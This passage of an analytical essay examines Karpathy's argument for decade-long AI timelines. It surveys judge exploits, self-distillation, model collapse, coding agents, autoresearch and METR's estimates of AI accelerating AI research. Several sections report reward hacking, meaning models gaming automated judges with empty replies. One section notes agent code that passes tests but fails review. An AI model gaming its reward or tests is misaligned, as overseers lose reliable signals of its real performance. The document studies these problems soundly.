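Mowshowitz agreed that fixing a judge one exploit at a time would fail. He wrote that one would need to detect automatically when a model was exploiting the judge, but he assumed the labs had already tried his next ten ideas. Patel had suggested something like a GAN, a pair of networks that improve by competing with each other.

Both ideas have since appeared in research. Zhao and colleagues tried the simplest repair. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and trained a judge to reject these openings. The new judge accepted almost none of the ten empty replies, although the researchers had kept those phrases out of its training data, and it agreed with human markers as well as before. It had learned to reject a whole class of exploit, which is more than patching "dhdhdhdh" in Karpathy's example would achieve, but it had no particular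 protection against other classes.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, came closer to Patel's suggestion. They trained one model to find weaknesses in a judge and another, the auditor, to recognize the exploits from the judge's internal activity. The auditor then reduced the reward for suspicious answers during ordinary training. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits on others. Ordinary judges remained weak, however. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open judges on pairs of answers, one sound and one designed to exploit them. The judges preferred the sound answer 68% to 84% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%.

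A month after the interview, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) published *DeepSeekMath-V2*, in which they trained a model to write mathematical proofs. Proofs have no final answer to check against an answer key, so mathematicians first marked a set of them as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a second model to reproduce the marks. That model could give the right mark while citing errors that weren't in the proof, so they trained another model to check whether the errors were real.

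They also made the proof-writer review its own work, with the reward

*R* = 0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (mark for the self-review).

The self-review scores well only if the model predicts its own mark accurately and describes the errors correctly. A model that writes a worthless proof can therefore earn 0.24 by admitting it, but earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate review earns 1. As the proof-writer improved, the researchers retrained the judge on the new proofs that the judge found hardest to mark, and in the last two rounds they no longer needed human markers.

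The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts marked the proofs, so these scores did not depend on the model's own judge. Karpathy was right that a fixed judge is dangerous, but DeepSeek showed that a model can learn a great deal from a judge that improves along with it. Proofs suit this method unusually well because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as an error, whereas there is no such clear standard for a business plan or a video edit.

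### Models that review their own attempts

After solving a problem, a person reviews which parts went well and which did not. Karpathy said language models had no equivalent. He had seen papers on adding one, but none with a method that worked convincingly at the scale of a leading lab.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, built one in January 2026. The model first answers a question and receives feedback, such as an error message. It then goes back over its own answer with the feedback in its context window and recalculates how likely each token should have been. Training moves the original model towards these revised probabilities. For each token, the reward is in effect

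log [π(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(token | question, earlier tokens)].

In one example, a user asks for a program that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is not to include *n*. When the model rereads its program with this feedback, it lowers the probability of the few tokens that caused the mistake and leaves the others almost unchanged. If the probability of one of those tokens falls from 50% to 5%, the token's reward is log 0.1, or −2.3. A token whose probability stays the same gets a reward of zero. Scoring each token this way is much closer to how a person reviews work than giving the whole answer one mark.

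On competitive programming problems, an eight-billion-weight model trained this way reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final score after generating a quarter as many answers. The method also helped when the only feedback was whether an answer was right or wrong, as in Karpathy's example. The model reread its failed attempts alongside a successful one, which raised the average score on science questions and tool use from 66.6% to 70.2%. In a related approach from *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model reads the feedback, writes a corrected second attempt, and then learns to produce that attempt the first time.

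Later work found two weaknesses. Judging each token separately can miss the late consequences of an early choice, and *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that this can leave a model with an inferior strategy even in a two-step problem. *Denser ≠ Better* reports that models trained on a series of tasks with Hübotter's method forgot much more than those trained with GRPO. Both would matter for an agent that has to manage long projects and keep its older skills.

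Leading labs had meanwhile adopted a closely related method, on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes this as combining the advantage of reinforcement learning, that a model learns from its own mistakes, with the detailed feedback of imitation. According to the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, the version with several teachers started with MiMo Flash v2 in January 2026. DeepSeek V4 followed in April, with more than ten specialist teachers. By July, Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* described distillation, including self-distillation, as widely used in that year's frontier models. The specialist teachers still have to learn their skills first, usually by ordinary reinforcement learning, so distillation spreads ability more efficiently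 but does not replace reinforcement learning.

### Ten reflections on the same chapter

Karpathy also wanted models to learn from reading as people do. He treats a book as a set of prompts for his own thoughts, whereas a model in pre-training only predicts the next token. A model could write down its thoughts about each chapter and train on them, but he said that doing this for long makes the model worse because its outputs are "silently collapsed". He said ChatGPT, for example, has about three jokes. Similarly, one reflection on a chapter looks fine, but ten are nearly the same.

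For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than 90% of the replies were variations on the same 25 jokes. That is more than the three jokes Karpathy mentioned, but still very few for a model trained on much of the internet.

Reinforcement learning can cause this narrowing even when it rewards every good answer equally. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the rest. Both methods earn the same reward, but A comes up three times as often, so training reinforces it three times as much in total. In the simplest mathematical version, one training step of size 1 raises the ratio of A to B from 3 to about 3.4, and further steps raise it more. Karpathy suggested rewarding a model for varied output, but warned that the model might drift into rare words or a language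 of its own. He thought labs had not tried very hard to keep output varied, because most users want one good answer rather than ten different ones.

Mowshowitz wished Karpathy had talked about this collapse for 50 minutes, and suspected it was more a matter of skill than a fundamental barrier. Karpathy thought that people collapse too, returning to the same thoughts as they age. Mowshowitz agreed, but considered this a sensible choice for someone with limited time left to benefit from new ideas, a limit that models don't have.

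### When training on synthetic text does damage

A model can produce a narrow range of outputs without getting worse at its work, but repeatedly training on its own output does lasting damage. Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits that had different-coloured tails.

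Rare material disappears first. If a phrase occurs on average once in a dataset, there is a 37% chance that a generated dataset of the same size will not contain it, and the next model then cannot learn it. The damage was much smaller when Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in every generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), kept all the original text and added each new dataset to it, and their models' errors levelled off instead of growing. They proved that, for a simple statistical model, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value.

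Labs can avoid the extreme form of the problem because they have no reason to throw away their original data. They also choose which generated text to train on. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* says that leading models now need synthetic data in the later stages of training, and that this worked only once models were about as good as GPT-4. In June 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel described reinforcement learning as a way of making synthetic data, in which the model generates many attempts, a checker picks out the correct ones, and the model learns to predict those. The checker adds information the model did not have, so the process does not merely reinforce the model's existing predictions.

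Reflections on a chapter are harder to select because there is no correct answer to check them against. One solution, which Behrouz and colleagues tested on small models in their "dreaming" experiment, is to favour practice material that measurably improves the model.

### Self-play and self-generated problems

Elsewhere in the interview, Karpathy asked why one language model could not invent problems for another to solve, much as AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. Patel's formula shows why self-play is so effective. An equally strong opponent that improves along with the player keeps the success rate near 50%, where each result conveys the most information.

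Andrew Zhao and colleagues had published such a system five months before the interview, in *Absolute Zero* (2025). One model both writes short programming puzzles and solves them, while ordinary software runs the code to check the answers. The model gets no reward for writing a puzzle that it always or never solves, and otherwise gets more reward for writing harder ones. This training used no puzzles or solutions from people, and it raised a seven-billion-weight model's average score on maths and coding tests by about ten percentage points. The maths scores rose even though all the puzzles were about code. But the method depends on software that can check answers by running the code, just as Go has rules that decide who won. It also started from a model that had already learned to program from human text.

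### Three, four or five more updates

Karpathy expected the idea of reviewing solutions to lead to a major update in how labs train models, and he thought they would need "three or four or five more" such updates. His examples of earlier ones were learning to imitate conversations, which he said took two to three years, and then reinforcement learning. If each new update also took two to three years and they came one after another, three to five would take six to 15 years. Karpathy did not make this calculation, but the range fits his estimate of a decade.

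The updates had begun to appear by late 2026. On-policy distillation is the strongest candidate, because several labs had made it part of their standard training within nine months of the interview. DeepSeek's combination of judge and self-review is a plausible second, though its clearest success was in mathematics. Self-distillation from feedback may become a third if researchers can stop it from making models forget. This pace is faster than one update every two or three years, and labs were working on several at once.

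It is less clear that these updates fixed the problems Karpathy complained about. In his June 2026 post, Patel doubted that models had become much better at learning from little data. He thought they had improved mainly because labs gave them more and better data. The new methods let models learn more from each attempt, but work best where software, a set of rules or an expert can identify what went wrong. Employees get no such feedback on much of their work, or get it months later.

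## Writing new code and automating AI research

At the pace Karpathy remembered, human researchers would need many years to make three to five more updates to training methods. AI systems that could find and test such updates themselves would shorten that time. He did not expect such systems soon, because coding agents had hardly helped him during the month he had just spent writing nanochat. When Patel suggested that this mattered for forecasting an explosion in AI research, Karpathy answered that it was "why my timelines are a bit longer", the most direct link he made between any premise and his estimate.

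### What the agents got wrong in nanochat

*nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a program written mostly in Python with PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. A small part, which trains the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, is written in Rust, a faster language. Renting a machine with eight GPUs, the chips that do the training, costs about $24 an hour. In four hours, for roughly $100, the program produces a model that can just about hold a conversation. Karpathy meant people to learn from the code, so he wanted it short and "very precisely arranged".

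He wrote most of it himself with autocomplete. He went to where the next piece of code belonged, typed a few letters, and accepted the model's suggestion if it was right. This was quicker than describing the code in English, because the position and first letters gave the model most of the information it needed. He also tried agents, and judged their work on the core of the program "not net useful".

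His main example concerned the eight GPUs. Each holds a copy of the model and reads different text, so each calculates a different gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights. The GPUs must exchange their gradients and all use the average,

*g* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₈)/8,

or the copies would drift apart into eight different models. PyTorch has a ready-made container for this, Distributed Data Parallel, which averages the gradients automatically while the GPUs are still calculating them. Karpathy had left it out and put his own routine inside the step that updates the weights. The agents kept trying to bring the container back. If one had added it and left his routine in place, the training would still have worked, since averaging eight equal numbers changes nothing. But the GPUs would have communicated twice, and the program would have contained machinery that its author had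 deliberately removed.

The agents also added try-catch statements, which intercept errors so that a program can keep running. These are useful in a commercial service that has to stay online, but they clutter a short training script, where a crash is often better than a run that continues for hours with something broken. The agents used outdated programming interfaces and made the code longer and more complicated than necessary.

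Karpathy blamed these failures on the models' memory of how people usually write such code. The program's size doesn't explain them. Nanochat was about 83,000 tokens, and he sometimes pasted the whole program into GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and got answers that were "surprisingly good" compared with those of a year earlier.

Agents did help in two places. Karpathy let one write much of the routine, non-critical code that generates a report at the end of training. He also used them to rewrite the tokenizer in Rust, a language he was fairly new to. He already had a Python version that he fully understood, and tests that would show whether the Rust version behaved correctly.

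### From one program to all of AI research

Patel described the usual story of how AI quickly reaches superintelligence. A lab takes a model that can build complete applications and runs a thousand or a million copies of it to look for small improvements to the design of neural networks. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, begins with coding agents that speed up research in this way. Karpathy answered Patel that models are not very good at code "that has never been written before", and that building new models requires such code. If he is right, agents will not soon do much to speed up AI research.

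Patel questioned how new nanochat's code was, since papers already described its design features. He wondered why a model could not add a well-known one such as RoPE, which gives a transformer information about the order of tokens. Karpathy replied that the models "know, but they don't fully know". They could recall the idea but not fit it into a program with its own style and assumptions. This weakness is narrower than an inability to write new code, because a program can be unusual, for example by using a custom routine to average gradients, without containing a discovery.

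The agents may have failed more for lack of a clear target than for lack of originality. For the tokenizer, the Python version defined exactly what the Rust version should do, and an agent could check its work against the tests. No test would have shown an agent that Karpathy did not want the container, because the trained model would have come out the same. If this explanation is right, agents should do better at research than his argument implies, since many experiments produce a number that shows whether a change worked.

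METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found something similar in a randomised trial with the tools of early 2025. Developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it was making them faster. METR (2025) also ran an agent alone on some of the same tasks. Its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review, where a reviewer would raise the kind of complaints Karpathy made.

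Karpathy's month building nanochat shows that agents in autumn 2025 could not take over every programming job, and few people were better qualified to judge. But his experience is weak evidence of how often agents fail at research code. He had no version built with agents to compare nanochat with. He also wanted code that students could read, which matters less for an experiment that a lab will run once and throw away. And he is an exceptionally good programmer, so a tool that wastes his time may still help most of his colleagues. Agents helped him more in Rust, where he had less experience.

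The step from new code to AI research also needs qualifying, because researchers spend much of their time on work that is not new. They clean data, start training runs, track down faults and plot results. If agents do a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*].

If agents did half the work ten times as fast, research as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, research would go at most twice as fast. Agents that never had an original idea could therefore still speed up research noticeably, but the work left to humans would limit the gain.

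### Compilers, search engines and the last tenth of the work

Patel compared autocomplete to earlier tools such as compilers, which translate a program into machine instructions. Those tools made programmers more productive without setting off an intelligence explosion. Karpathy went further and said he had trouble telling where AI begins. He saw one long process in which computing speeds up its own development, including through code editors, automatic error checks and even search engines. At each step, people hand over a little more low-level work and move up to a more abstract level.

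This is a fair description of the past, and it explains why he was not impressed by the news that AI was now helping to write AI. But a gradual handover need not produce a gradual increase in speed. If the automated part takes no time, the speedup factor in the formula above becomes 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half of the work then doubles the speed, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Compilers never came close to automating all of the work, because people still had to decide what the program should do, but an agent that chooses its own experiments might. The main limit would then be the time that experiments take to run, since better agents do not by themselves provide more GPUs.

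### FutureSearch on whether the labs were trying

FutureSearch responded to the interview in *AI 2027 Six Months Later*. It had co-written the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, but expected "superhuman coders", systems better than the best human engineers at the programming that AI research needs, to take about three times as long as its co-authors did. It considered Karpathy's technical case a better argument against short timelines than its own, at least for experts. Its own argument was that the *AI 2027* scenario requires at least one lab to devote most of its resources to AI for internal use, and it doubted that many labs would give up the revenue.

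According to FutureSearch, Anthropic was concentrating on faster research and used Claude Code heavily inside the company. OpenAI had built Codex but had moved strongly towards consumers, with a video app and shopping features. Google DeepMind had changed little. FutureSearch thought xAI and Meta were more interested in AI companions, and Meta in advertising too. It also considered Anthropic the lab most concerned with safety, and so the most likely to slow down if its models became dangerous. It called all this light evidence for a slow start.

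A list of products is a poor guide to how a lab uses its computers internally, and this one was soon out of date. By late 2026 OpenAI was also studying how much AI sped up its own researchers. The point about slowing down has held up better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs should set limits on their models' measured progress and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor the models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures.

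### How coding agents changed Karpathy's own work

Ten weeks after the interview, Karpathy wrote in a post, reproduced in Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026), that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He thought he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the tools of the past year, and he blamed his failure to do so on a lack of skill. According to Business Today (2025), he compared the tools to alien technology that had arrived with no manual.

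In January 2026 Karpathy said that he had written about 80% of his code by hand in November and left 20% to agents, and that the proportions had reversed in December. He called this the biggest change to his way of working in about two decades of programming. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

His list of their faults had changed less. The Decoder reported that he still found agents making wrong assumptions and building on them without checking or asking. They also wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do, and shortened them only when he pointed this out. These are close to his complaints about nanochat. But in October he had asked whether the agents were useful after he had cleaned up after their mistakes, and that answer could change from no to yes even if the same faults remained. He now advised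 people to watch agents "like a hawk" on code that mattered.

He also said that the main effect was on how much he could take on, more than on his speed. He started projects that would not have been worth the effort before, or that he did not know enough to attempt. Such reports are hard to turn into a measure of acceleration, because a programmer may produce several times as much code while the most important work goes only slightly faster. The December and January posts, like his account of nanochat, are also one expert's impressions. They carry more weight mainly because other evidence soon supported them, some of it from nanochat itself.

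### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy set an agent to improve nanochat's training without him, using a system he called autoresearch. According to Garry's List, the small version he released has three important files. One is fixed. The second contains the training code, about 630 lines that only the agent edits. The third is a page of plain English in which a person tells the agent how to do the research.

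The agent changes the training code, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, and checks the model's validation loss, which is the average penalty for wrong predictions on text the model has not trained on. If the loss is lower than before, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries another.

Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent tried about 700 changes over two days on nanochat and found 20 that helped. The agent found them on a 12-layer model, and they also worked when Karpathy applied all 20 to a 24-layer model. They cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). That is 11% less time for a program that an expert had already tuned by hand.

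The test on the larger model matters because anyone who tries 700 changes will find a few that seem to help by luck, and lucky results would not normally carry over to another model. If one useless change in a hundred happened to lower the loss slightly, the agent would have kept about seven of them. About 97% of the agent's ideas failed. That rate would be intolerable in a colleague whose work someone had to review, but it hardly mattered here because the computer rejected the failures automatically, using few resources.

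The experiment shows that agents can do a large and useful part of AI research without being able to respect a programmer's style or guess his intentions, provided that a quick measurement can separate good changes from bad ones. Karpathy had overlooked this in his original argument. The experiment does not show that agents had overcome the weakness he described in October, because nobody asked this agent to respect his style or guess his intentions. He now thought that agents could improve anything that can be measured reasonably efficiently in the same way. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain on a company model after 37 experiments overnight.

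Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods for searching automatically through network designs and settings, mostly by random variation or by imitating evolution. He answered that the older searches were "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from previous experiments and look things up on the internet.

Six savings of 11% in a row would halve the training time, but later searches may find less. Scale is a harder problem, because a frontier model has a far larger codebase and its training run takes too long to repeat 700 times. Researchers have to test ideas on small models and hope that they work on big ones. Karpathy proposed having a swarm of agents tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones, while people "(optionally) contribute on the edges". He expected every frontier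 lab to do this and called it "the final boss battle". He wrote that it would be much more complex at scale, but that it was "just engineering" and would work. Five months earlier, he had cited agents' weakness at this kind of work as a reason for long timelines.

### The move to Anthropic

On 19 May 2026 Karpathy announced that he was joining Anthropic's pre-training team. Axios reported that he would help launch a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research, work that he had thought agents were particularly bad at. He said the next few years at the frontier would be "especially formative". Eureka Labs paused its work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic to supercharge Claude’s pre-training with AI*.

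By early December 2026 Karpathy had not publicly revised his ten-year estimate. That estimate was for an agent that one would hire like an employee, while his statements since the interview concern programming and research, so he could hold both views. His move to a frontier lab is not evidence that he changed his estimate. People join labs for many reasons, and someone who expected useful research agents in three years and general employees in nine could reasonably have taken the same job. The job gave him far more knowledge of the work inside a frontier lab, but it also meant he worked for a company that sold agents.

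### How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was still much worse at choosing what to work on. In a later post, from September 2026, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26% took no human time, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, leaving out any help AI gave with the other 74%. The increase since February is more striking than the August level.

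METR tried to measure the effect on overall progress. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would then have progressed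 at roughly 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

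The finding had consequences under Anthropic's own safety rules, which set a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI research done by AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) was not surprised by the finding, but was surprised that others were. He recalled that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

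A rival explanation, which does not involve research agents, is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so each lab had doubled its pace once. This explanation fits METR's own view that other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It accounts for only one lasting increase in pace, so a second increase at Anthropic would be strong evidence against it.

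### OpenAI's pre-training loss

The other much-discussed measurement came from OpenAI, which published the loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms per token, the probability that a typical model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

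It is less clear what caused the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman had described Spud, an OpenAI model from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. On gw's account, several larger models could then follow quickly because OpenAI had more computing power than it had been able to use. The line would be steep because the results of ordinary human research arrived late and all at once, and it would flatten once OpenAI had caught up.

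Loss also leaves out much of what makes an agent useful. Kaplan pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. It also measures one prediction at a time, whereas an agent has to produce thousands of tokens that add up to a solution. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested in December that models differ in how well they use a long output, and that this might explain why OpenAI's loss had broken its trend while broader indices of capability had not. The sample has some bearing on Karpathy's premise because it consisted of a frontier lab's private code. Models were rapidly getting better at predicting code they had never seen, although predicting the next token of someone else's program is easier than designing the program.

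### Tadepalli's objections

In an explainer, Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings on Anthropic. Two weeks later, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people had changed their forecasts too quickly.

One of his objections concerns the computing power used for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in compute for training, but not in compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thought such growth very likely, because a lab has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. By that reasoning, some of the extra compute is an indirect effect of AI. Separating it from AI's direct effects still matters for forecasting, because a lab has to buy more chips to keep that part of the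 acceleration going.

He also doubted how much AI helped each researcher. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported working up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had used a more cautious factor of seven in his explainer, which implied that Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers before giving up its best models. The figure is so high because people who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and wait for one another. His numbers fit a rule in which research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers. Under that rule, working seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times the staff, so one forty-ninth of the researchers, about 2%, could match the output of the full staff working without those models.

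When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to use a frontier model instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same rule, this implies that people worked about 1.3 times as fast, since the square root of 1/0.6 is 1.29. In Greenblatt's model, that speedup produces only 1.10 to 1.12 times as much overall progress. Tadepalli expected the true figure to be slightly higher. He suspected that people exaggerate when asked for a multiple and generalise from their best days. METR's earlier trial supports him, since its developers felt faster but were slower. Karpathy's remark about being ten times more powerful calls for the same caution.

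The survey is less damaging than it looks because its baseline was GPT-5.2, which could already write code. The answers therefore measure the benefit of newer models over an older one, not over having no AI. They also come from a different company. Multiplying Tadepalli's two modest factors, 1.24 for compute and about 1.1 for AI assistance, gives a little under 1.4, which is well short of METR's 1.9 but very close to METR's estimate with all developers included.

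If better internal models were the key to progress, the leading labs should have widened their lead. Tadepalli had dismissed Google DeepMind as a contender for this reason, but by November its new Gemini models were doing extremely well on benchmarks. He admitted that its unreleased models might still lag behind other labs'. DeepMind's recovery weakens the idea that an early lead in automated research becomes permanent, though a lab could also catch up by automating its own research.

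None of these objections is enough to justify Karpathy's inference. Even on Tadepalli's lowest figures, AI speeds up AI research within about a year of the interview, and the disagreement is over how much. Tadepalli's remaining objection bears more directly on the ten years. METR studied whether AI can automate AI research, but people with long timelines usually doubt instead that an AI that excels at AI research would soon lead to a system that matches top experts at nearly everything. The data for other kinds of work might be slow to collect, however fast the research goes. Tadepalli found this plausible but had not studied it enough to argue for it. If Patel is right that automated researchers would find learning algorithms that work for any job, an employee-like agent could arrive far sooner than Karpathy said. But a lack of good data on ordinary jobs could delay it even in a lab that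 had automated most of its own research.

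## Reliability and the comparison with self-driving cars

An agent can do a job well once and still fail too often for anyone to rely on it. Karpathy expected this problem to take years to solve. He told Patel that many of his intuitions about it came from his work on self-driving cars at Tesla.

### Demos, products and nines

In 1986 Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a truck that drove itself on roads. Around 2014 a friend at Waymo, then a Google project, gave Karpathy a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. Waymo did not offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

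Karpathy called this the gap between demo and product, and said it is especially large where failures have serious consequences. A product has to cope with whatever its users encounter, while a demo only has to work while people are watching, usually in conditions its makers have chosen. He said he was now "very unimpressed by demos", above all those prepared for an audience, though he thought a demo he could try himself was a little better.

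He described the work in between as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. He said each further nine takes the same amount of work. The second nine removes 90 failures per thousand attempts and the third removes only nine, but the remaining failures are rarer and more varied. A team has to drive ten times as far to see the same number of them, and fixing one may not help with the next.

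Karpathy thought Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there. He did not specify whether he was counting per mile, per trip or by some other unit. The unit affects how many nines a team needs, but not how many it gains. Patel put the rate for human drivers at one mistake every 400,000 miles, which is a reliability of 99.99975% per mile, or more than five nines.

### What the nines do to a long task

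Agents need high reliability because small errors accumulate. If a task has *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the whole task with probability *pⁿ*. For a task of 100 steps, the results are:

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

An agent with the reliability in the top row of this table needs three more nines to match the bottom row. At Tesla's pace, each nine takes between 1.7 and 2.5 years, so three would take five to seven and a half years. Karpathy did not derive his estimate this way, but the result is compatible with a decade once some time is added for memory and the other missing abilities.

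The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that a single error ruins the task, and that every nine takes the same amount of work. The second assumption is the least realistic for software. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its own mistakes, its reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% even if it gets no better at the individual steps. Coding agents do this when they run a program's tests and fix what fails, whereas a car cannot undo a collision. The calculation also assumes that engineers do as much work each year as Tesla's team did, so that equal work per nine means equal time per nine. But far more people and money went into language models in 2025 than Tesla ever put into Autopilot.

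### Where agents differ from cars

Patel mentioned a common objection to the comparison, that self-driving took so long because a failure can kill someone. The objection can be made more exact. Suppose a finished task is worth *V* and an undetected failure costs *C*. Delegating the task pays only if

*p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*).

How many nines of reliability an agent needs depends on the job. If a failure costs as much as a success earns, 50% reliability is enough. If a failure costs 100 times as much, the agent needs 99%, and if it costs 10,000 times as much, the agent needs 99.99%.

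Karpathy accepted that mistakes matter little in vibe coding. But in serious commercial software, one mistake can expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and he said it was "almost unbounded how terrible something could be". Patel added that agents write code constantly, so even very rare mistakes would soon occur. If one agent working at a human pace made a catastrophic mistake every seven years, a thousand of them would make one every two and a half days.

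Human programmers also leak data and break important systems, and companies use reviews, tests and gradual releases to limit the damage. An agent working under the same controls only needs to be about as safe as a human programmer. Karpathy's warning applies most strongly to agents that act without those controls, or that produce more code than anyone can review.

Patel also pointed out that self-driving teams had spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, so that a car could interpret someone waving it down the road. Language models now come with much of this. He suggested that putting an AI into a new occupation might be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy was not sure how much of this ability came without extra work. He granted that a special-purpose system may be harder to build in one respect, since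 it does not emerge from more general training, but he still saw many gaps in what the models understood. Their uneven abilities support him, because a model that writes excellent code may be poor at editing video, while a car that drives well in Phoenix can probably handle most streets in Dallas.

Karpathy conceded more on cost. Another copy of a model is far cheaper than another car, and he said bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. He also roughly agreed that a car needs a small, fast network because it has to react immediately, while an agent doing office work can use a much larger one. He then raised the problems of law, insurance and public opinion. People had disabled Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them, and he wondered what the equivalent would be for agents.

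### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how long a task agents can manage is METR's time horizon. Karpathy was not a fan of it, as Mowshowitz noted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do well-defined tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which amounts to

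probability of success = 1/[1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ],

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the agent works for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

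| Model | METR's estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
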